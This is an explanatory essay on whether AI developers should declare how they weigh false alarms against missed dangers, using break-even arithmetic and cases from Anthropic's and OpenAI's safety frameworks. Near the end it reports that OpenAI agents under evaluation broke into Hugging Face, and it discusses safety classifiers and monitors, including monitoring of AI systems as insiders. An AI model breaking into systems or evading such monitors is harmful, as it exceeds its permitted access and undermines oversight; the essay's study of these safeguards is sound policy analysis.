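# Should AI Developers Publicly Declare Which Direction of Error They Prefer?

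## Two kinds of error and the price put on each

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model before release for abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks on its own. The tests are often inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, several developers announced in 2025 either that a new model had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out a dangerous level of ability.

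A developer in that position must still choose whether to release the model as it stands or restrict it by delaying it, limiting who may use it or adding safeguards. Restricting a safe model is a *false alarm*, and releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed is a *missed danger*.

After a false alarm, customers wait or go without, scientists lose a useful tool, and the company loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a less careful rival. After a missed danger, people may die. Almost everyone would call the miss worse, but it is harder to say *how much* worse. A developer has to answer that question in practice when it sets its rule for restricting models, because a stricter rule produces more false alarms and fewer misses. A developer's *error preference* is its position on which error it would rather commit, and by how much. A *declaration* is any public statement of that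 position, whether in words, as a range or as an exact number. Whether developers ought to make one depends in part on what it would mean and what an outsider could do with it.

### What developers publish now

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents.

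Most frameworks rest on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, all twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

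A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how likely harm would then be or how much harm the developer is prepared to accept. A *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, would come closer to describing these. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, gives three reasons why developers have mostly avoided risk thresholds: AI lacks the accident record that aviation has, its failures may be unprecedented, and setting such a limit means "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs". The first two are problems of measurement, but better measurement would not remove the third, which requires developers to decide what they want.

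*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a systematic check of whether any of the frameworks weigh the two errors against each other. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and none documented how it had arrived at a tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability of such harm that it would accept. The criteria covered risk tolerance and not the relative weight of the two errors, but a company that has not said how much risk it accepts is unlikely to have said how many false alarms it would tolerate to avoid one miss.

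Newer documents come closer to putting a price on each error, but only in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule out that they had, which indicates the direction of error it prefers. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to explain publicly whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified. Neither document gives a figure, and no developer appears to have published one.

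Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one. The developer sets it through its choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model carries an expected cost of p × M, since the developer pays only if the model is dangerous. Restricting it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

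p × M > (1 − p) × F.

The *loss ratio* R is M divided by F. A ratio of 99 to 1 means that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Dividing both sides of the inequality by F and solving for p gives

p > 1 / (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Above it the developer should restrict, and below it the developer should release.

| Loss ratio | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
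| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% |
| 49 to 1 | 2% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.1% |

Doctors have used the same reasoning for half a century. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, in 1975 Pauker and Kassirer described a "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which a clinician with no further tests to order is indifferent between treating and not treating. Despite repeated attempts to quantify this threshold, clinicians have not agreed on how to determine it. It varies with the severity of the patient's condition and with how much weight individual doctors and patients give each risk.

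The loss ratio compares the extra loss from each error over the correct decision in the same circumstances, because restricting a dangerous model also delays its release and forgoes revenue. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units and a restriction causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model then loses 100 units where restricting it would have lost 1, so the miss adds 99. Restricting a safe model loses 1 unit where releasing it would have lost nothing, so the false alarm adds 1. The loss ratio is 99 to 1, and the break-even probability is 1%. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that although two possible decisions and two possible states of the world produce four losses, a single parameter determines which decision is best, so one number could in principle express an error preference.

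The ratio also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company that counts only its own lost sales and legal exposure may arrive at a very different ratio from one that counts everybody's losses. A published figure would mean little unless the developer also said whose losses it counted.

Declining to choose a ratio does not avoid the choice, because common scoring methods already imply one. The usual score for a yes-or-no test is *accuracy*, the share of cases it gets right. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising losses at a ratio of 1 to 1. They also had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three. In prostate cancer screening, their example, this ratio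 gives equal weight to a miss, which may mean death, and a false alarm, which may mean needless treatment that leaves the patient impotent. A developer that weighed the two errors equally when deciding whether to release a model would release one with a 49% chance of being dangerous.

### When a test can change the decision

Developers run tests rather than deciding on a hunch about p alone, and the loss ratio determines what they should do with the results.

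In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 5% chance its model is dangerous. The developer's test flags 90% of dangerous models, but also 20% of safe ones. Of a thousand such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would flag 45 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 45 in 235 chance of being dangerous, or about 19%. It would clear 5 dangerous models and 760 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 5 in 765 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.65%.

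At a ratio of 20 to 1 the break-even probability is about 4.8%. A flagged model lies above it and a cleared one below, so the developer follows the test. At 200 to 1 the break-even probability falls to about 0.5%, and even a cleared model exceeds that. The developer restricts whatever the test result. At 2 to 1 the break-even probability is 33%, which not even a flagged model reaches, and the developer releases whatever the test result. Adding up the losses over the thousand models, with one false alarm as the unit, confirms it:

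| Loss ratio | Release all | Restrict all | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | **100** | 950 | 200 |
| 20 to 1 | 1,000 | 950 | **290** |
| 200 to 1 | 10,000 | **950** | 1,190 |

The test affects the developer's decision only if a miss is between about 4 and 152 times as bad as a false alarm. Restricting the flagged models prevents 45 misses but causes 190 false alarms, so it is worth it only if a miss is more than about 4.2 times as bad. Releasing the cleared models avoids 760 false alarms but allows 5 misses, so it is worth it only if a miss is less than 152 times as bad.

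Pauker and Kassirer worked out the clinical counterpart of this range. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. In the invented example, with the ratio still at 20 to 1, the test can change the decision only if the developer's initial probability of danger is between about 1.1% and 29%.

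In the example, developers with ratios of 5 to 1 and 150 to 1 behave identically, even though they disagree enormously about how bad a miss is. For that decision, declaring a rough range would serve as well as declaring an exact figure. Flores and colleagues similarly propose scoring a test over a plausible range of thresholds instead of a single one. Their example, from a discussion of lymph node biopsies, is a range of 5% to 20%, which corresponds to loss ratios between 19 to 1 and 4 to 1.

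A rough range is less useful as tests get worse, because the developer's decision then depends more on its error preference. Suppose the test still flags 90% of dangerous models but now also flags 80% of safe ones. A flag then raises the probability of danger only from 5% to 5.6%, and a clear result lowers it only to 2.6%. The test now affects the decision only at ratios between about 17 and 38. A developer at 50 to 1, which would have followed the better test, now restricts every model. Something like this may be happening. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessment than it would like.

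### Reading a preference off a decision

The break-even rule can also be used to infer a developer's loss ratio from its decisions. Suppose a developer releases a model that it believes has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it is acting on its own preference, its break-even probability must be at least 2%, so its loss ratio is at most 49 to 1. If it later restricts another model at 5%, its ratio must be at least 19 to 1. An outsider who knows both probabilities and both decisions can work out that the ratio is between 19 and 49, even though the developer never stated one.

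Laidlaw and Russell study this kind of inference in general, under the name *inverse decision theory*. Their main finding is that decisions reveal priorities only when they are made under uncertainty. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so outsiders can't learn from that traveller's release how the authorities weigh liberty against public health. They can learn something when a traveller has some symptoms and no test result, because people with different priorities will decide differently. Likewise, outsiders learn nothing about an AI developer's ratio when it releases an obviously harmless model.

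The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many fall near the break-even point and how precise the estimate must be. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number needed. A hospital makes thousands of comparable decisions, enough for a good estimate. An AI developer releases perhaps a few major models a year, and the danger changes from one to the next, so the bounds on the estimate will probably stay wide.

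A bigger obstacle is that the method requires the developer's own probability. If outsiders put the danger at 2% but the developer privately put it at 0.1%, the release shows only that the developer's ratio is at most 999 to 1. In general, a release shows only that R × p / (1 − p) is at most one, which is true of both a careless developer and a careful one with an optimistic estimate. The developer may also have acted against its own preference, for example under deadline pressure. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can sometimes recover an imperfect decision-maker's preferences, but the observer must know a good deal about the limited set of rules the decision-maker was choosing among, and few outsiders know that about a company.

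Suppose a developer has publicly declared that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If it then releases a model, it has in effect claimed that the probability of danger is below 1%, and outside experts can dispute that claim. Without the ratio, they can object to the release, but they cannot tell whether they disagree with the developer about the probability of danger or about how bad each error is.

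### Error rates are not error costs

Declaring a preferred direction of error is different from publishing a test's error rates, which developers could do more comfortably. In the invented example, the test has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%. Two developers could use that test and publish both figures, yet act in opposite ways on every model because one weighs the two errors at a ratio of 2 to 1 and the other at 200 to 1.

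*On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) treated the choice of a test as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Applied to AI models, the method has an evaluator first set the share of safe models they are willing to flag (the false-alarm rate), then look for the test that misses the fewest dangerous ones. The best test divides how often dangerous models would produce the observed result by how often safe models would, and flags the model when this *likelihood ratio* exceeds some cut-off. The calculation does not include how harmful each error is, and it does not determine the false-alarm rate, which someone has to choose.

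The relative harm of the two errors can set the cut-off for restricting a model. Under the break-even rule, the developer should restrict whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p) / (p × R), where p is the probability of danger before the test and R is the harm of missing a dangerous model divided by the harm of restricting a safe one. If p is 5%, the cut-off is 19 / R. When R is 20, the cut-off is 0.95, so the developer restricts even if dangerous and safe models produce the result about equally often. When R is 200, the cut-off is 0.095, so the developer restricts even if safe models produce the result ten times as often as dangerous ones. A reader can calculate R from the cut-off and p, but not from the error rates alone.

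### Safeguards come in degrees

The developer described so far has two options, but real developers have more. Anthropic has described tiered access, in which it vets certain partners and adjusts the safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that when the company rated its Astra model as reaching its highest threshold for cyberattack ability, it called for stronger safeguards for release rather than simply withholding the model.

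Intermediate options change the arithmetic. Suppose the costs are as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Action | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 100 |
| Release with safeguards | 1 | 20 |
| Withhold | 10 | 0 |

Safeguards add little loss here and prevent most of the harm. In the choice between open and safeguarded release, a miss adds 80 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1. The ratio is 80 to 1, so the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger passes about 1.2%. In the choice between safeguarded release and withholding, a miss adds 20 and a false alarm adds 9. The ratio is only about 2.2 to 1, so the developer should withhold the model only if the probability of danger is above 31%.

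The developer thus has two loss ratios that differ by a factor of 36, even though its values haven't changed. If it announced only "80 to 1", readers might expect it to withhold any model with more than a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which it does not intend to do. A numerical declaration would have to name the two actions it compares. A developer with five levels of safeguard would need four ratios, one for each step up.

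## Anthropic: safeguards for dangers that could not be ruled out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the oldest safety framework, and until February 2026 it had an explicit rule for cases where testers could not tell whether a model was dangerous. The policy sorted models into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded against opportunistic theft of a model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. ASL-3 requires stronger safeguards of both kinds, enough to hold off sophisticated attackers without government backing.

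A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore had to justify using lighter safeguards, and applied ASL-3 if the tests were inconclusive.

This rule gives the direction of Anthropic's error preference but not its size. "Sufficiently far below" might mean that staff were 90% sure a model was not dangerous, which corresponds to a loss ratio of 9 to 1, or 99.9% sure, which corresponds to 999 to 1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company first applied ASL-3, committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a number for those levels. The early versions also included a much more burdensome restriction. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could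 not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, as its first model under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but the company had already begun building them because it thought the next models might.

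The main worry was biological weapons. Anthropic described one trial in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
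|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

In its threat modelling, Anthropic treated a multiple of 5 or more as a significant additional risk and a multiple of 2.8 or less as acceptable. Opus 4's multiple was just under 2.8. But each group had only eight to ten people, and the margin of error was 13 points either way for both the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group. If both scores were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic judged the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

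Anthropic released the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Both decisions also rested on other evidence, so the trial does not establish an exact cut-off, but the company evidently wanted a larger margin from 2.8 than Opus 4 had.

Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 and would need more detailed study to find out. It said it applied the safeguards without waiting for the answer because its policy let it "err on the side of caution", and because starting early gave it time to test and refine them before it needed them. Anthropic thus explicitly declared which direction of error it preferred, but only for this decision.

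### What the precaution cost, and what it implies

The safeguards against misuse relied on *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic expected them to make Claude refuse only a very narrow set of topics. When its researchers tried an earlier version on real traffic at the start of 2025, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by nearly 24%. For security, Anthropic put in place more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. No figure for lost sales or delay appears to be public. The early start presumably shortened any delay.

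Nobody can calculate a loss ratio from this decision, because Anthropic published no probability that Opus 4 was dangerous. If staff put the probability at 10%, adding the safeguards implies that they thought leaving them off a dangerous model was at least 9 times as bad as adding them to a safe one. If they put it at 2%, the implied ratio is at least 49 to 1.

Anthropic could also have withheld the model, but it chose not to. If it put the probability of danger at 10%, this choice implies that it thought releasing a dangerous model behind ASL-3 safeguards was at most 9 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The two bounds do not conflict, because they compare different pairs of actions. Safeguards that inconvenience a few customers are worth adding even when the probability of danger is small, so a company with ordinary values could have made the same choice. The activation is good evidence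 that Anthropic followed its rule, but much weaker evidence that it was unusually cautious.

The case for releasing the model also depended on the safeguards working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company revised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, but to no higher than "low". The gap means that if the model had a danger Anthropic had missed, releasing it with safeguards instead of withholding it would have done more harm than the company assumed at the time.

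### From ruling a danger out to arguing that it is tolerable

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which moved the AI Safety Levels to an appendix. The main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety plans, and periodic Risk Reports with provisions for outside review. Anthropic treats the industry recommendations as more demanding than its own plans, and writes of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

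Under the old policy, each model passed or failed depending on whether Anthropic had shown it to be far enough below the threshold. In a Risk Report, the company instead argues for an overall level of risk and has to explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August illustrates the new standard of proof. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful aims that its developers have missed) is "very unlikely", and supports this with claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given particular kinds of evidence.

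Anthropic presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. There is a good argument for it whatever the company's motives. Anthropic had said that one of its thresholds was becoming increasingly hard to rule out. If a rule requires safeguards until someone rules out a danger, and nobody can rule anything out, then every model will need safeguards whatever the tests find. The new policy also requires the company to discuss benefits, and therefore what would be lost in a false alarm, which the old rule left out.

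Critics replied that Anthropic had given up the part of the policy that could bind it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He found little in it likely to constrain the company beyond the duty to keep publishing reports and a roadmap, and the requirement that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approve large advances in capability. A broken promise to give reasons is harder for outsiders to prove than a breach of the old rule, under which they could point to an inconclusive test and ask where the safeguards were.

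The quality of those reasons then matters a great deal, and reviewers have criticized it. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that in the August report the company several times conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

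Version 3.0 does not make it any easier for outsiders to infer a loss ratio. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and Anthropic goes ahead with a model at that level of risk, the reader will infer a ratio of at most 19 to 1. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.5% will infer a ratio of at most 199 to 1 from the same decision.

### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that models could help build their successors faster than people can understand and control the process. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the definition in the policy that took effect in July 2026. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold, but the company does not think it is close to having one. It can also meet the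 threshold through the pace of progress, under these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

These conditions set different standards of proof. "Plausible" is a low bar, typical of a cautious rule. "Expect" ordinarily means to think something more likely than not, and a rule that requires action only above 50% probability treats the two errors as equally bad. If Anthropic had worded the condition on pace like the old rule for ASL-3, it would have had to treat the threshold as met until it could show that the pace of progress was well short of double.

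In August 2026, Anthropic told the public in its Risk Report that AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

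METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

Neither organisation published a probability. If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that it had crossed the threshold, treating it as uncrossed implies a loss ratio of at most 1.5 to 1. At 20%, the ratio is at most 4 to 1. These are low ratios for a company that had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. They may still have been reasonable, because a few months' delay in recognising that the threshold had been crossed would have done little harm if the models of the time posed little risk. Anthropic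 may also have been reporting its best estimate, without thinking of the sentence as a choice between errors. But the threshold was meant to trigger action, so saying that it was uncrossed postponed that action.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to disclose risks to investors in its prospectus. In the original filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had already seen in its current models.

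The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Zinner argues that this is why it matters that the policy lets the company consider expectations. By the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research that produced it is over, and a company that waits for the scores may decide too late. This argument is strong, and Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration supports it.

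An outside measurement was also available by then. From August to October METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff, and it published the result as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa collects the figures:

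| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| Index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October 2026, again with much uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, thought this estimate was enough to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 6 November 2026). If she was right, the company could have based its decision on what it had observed.

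The decision of 10 November looks precautionary, because Anthropic acted before it had observed a doubling in its current models. Whether it was depends on how likely Anthropic thought a doubling was. If it put the chance at 10%, declaring the threshold met implies that it considered a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it put the chance at 90%, even a company that considered a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss would have made the same declaration. Anthropic did not publish its probability, nor did it say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Readers therefore cannot infer from the decision how it weighed misses against false alarms.

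A false alarm would probably have done little harm. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders ("humans as well as AI systems themselves"), do more security research and systematically check its models' alignment. Much of this would be useful even if the forecast turned out wrong. Disclosure was also the legally safer choice, since investors can sue over a material risk that a prospectus leaves out but have far less to complain about if a warning proves premature. Anthropic may therefore have been motivated by its own legal exposure as well as by concern for public safety, and the filing does not show how much each mattered.

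A miss could be much worse. Cotra reasons that research labour is only one input to progress, so AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of 2, perhaps by a factor of 10, to double the overall pace. If faster research yields better models that speed up research again, each month of delay in recognising the threshold does more harm than the last. The right loss ratio would then rise over time, and a figure that Anthropic declared in July might be far too low by November. But METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. If the gains do not carry over to the harder task of choosing what to work on, the process may compound slowly or not at all.

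Outsiders are badly placed to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is commercially convenient but also serious, since publishing ways to speed up research could increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. METR noted that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

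The redactions would also make a declared loss ratio less useful here. METR could have compared the ratio with the forecasts it saw to work out whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold met sooner, but everyone else would have had no probability to compare it with.

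## OpenAI: precautionary ratings and a shelved model

Two months after Anthropic released Opus 4, OpenAI made much the same choice about one of its models, although its safety framework did not require it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, *High* and *Critical*. A model at *High* would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at *Critical* could open an unprecedented route.

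| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
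| Self-improvement | Is worth a capable research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, and must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

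An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So if OpenAI has an error preference, it is largely the chief executive's, subject to the board.

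The framework has no rule for doubtful cases like the one Anthropic had. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but does not say which it would give up if it could not have both. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the advisory group then weighs all the evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the older document as "the foundation".

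### ChatGPT agent: High without definitive evidence

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company rated it High in biology and chemistry in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), but conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than its predecessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts rated its average success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but also found errors that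 could set a semi-experienced person back months.

OpenAI's stated reason was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement looked minor, but several together can carry a model across a threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the last one may never find a step big enough to justify a new rating. This is a good reason for precaution even for a developer with a modest loss ratio.

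OpenAI also tested novices, people with science backgrounds outside biology. They sat one quiz with search engines and another with ChatGPT agent as well. The average scores, with 95% margins of error, were:

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed this study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that the model did not have one. The figures count against an effect that large but don't rule out a moderate one. On the abrin quiz, the gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the margins of error would allow one twice as big. A developer mainly worried about misses would want a study large enough to exclude moderate effects too. The participants also used a version of the product with early safeguards on and had an hour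 per quiz, whereas OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months. The study is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them, which the rating was meant to measure.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical commentary, said that OpenAI had not disclosed whether it had put the required security controls in place, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

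OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason soon afterwards. By December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). About a year after the first precautionary rating, test results for OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did meet the High threshold. That supports the worry about small steps, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT agent's rating was a false alarm, and probably nobody will ever know.

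### A preference built into a filter

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers when asked for biological information that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier then flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a slower AI monitor, which determined whether the user could see the answer. Staff could ban users who kept probing for restricted information, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

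OpenAI published error rates for both filters. *Recall* is the share of targeted content that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Monitor: is this dangerous? (hard cases) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

In a note under the figures, OpenAI explains that it "put safety first by optimizing for high recall", even though this would sometimes block safe uses. Elsewhere it describes its policy as conservative and says it thinks refusing harmless questions is the more likely error. OpenAI thus declares which error it prefers and provides numbers as well.

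For every 100 dangerous answers in the test, the monitor caught 84, missed 16 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones, or nearly three false alarms per miss. That ratio does not show how many false alarms OpenAI would accept to avoid one miss. To work that out, an outsider would need to know which settings OpenAI turned down. If a stricter setting would have caught five more dangerous answers but also wrongly flagged 60 more harmless ones, and OpenAI rejected it, then OpenAI considers one miss less bad than 12 false alarms. The company published only one setting for each filter.

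The classifier's errors also cost different amounts from the monitor's. When the classifier wrongly flags a conversation, the only consequence is a second check, so OpenAI can afford to set it to catch nearly everything, and it did require a recall of at least 95%. When the monitor wrongly flags an answer, a user loses it. (The two recall figures aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases.)

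### Astra and the Critical rating

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might meet the framework's upper threshold, Critical, for cyber capabilities, and it slowed the release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, this was possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

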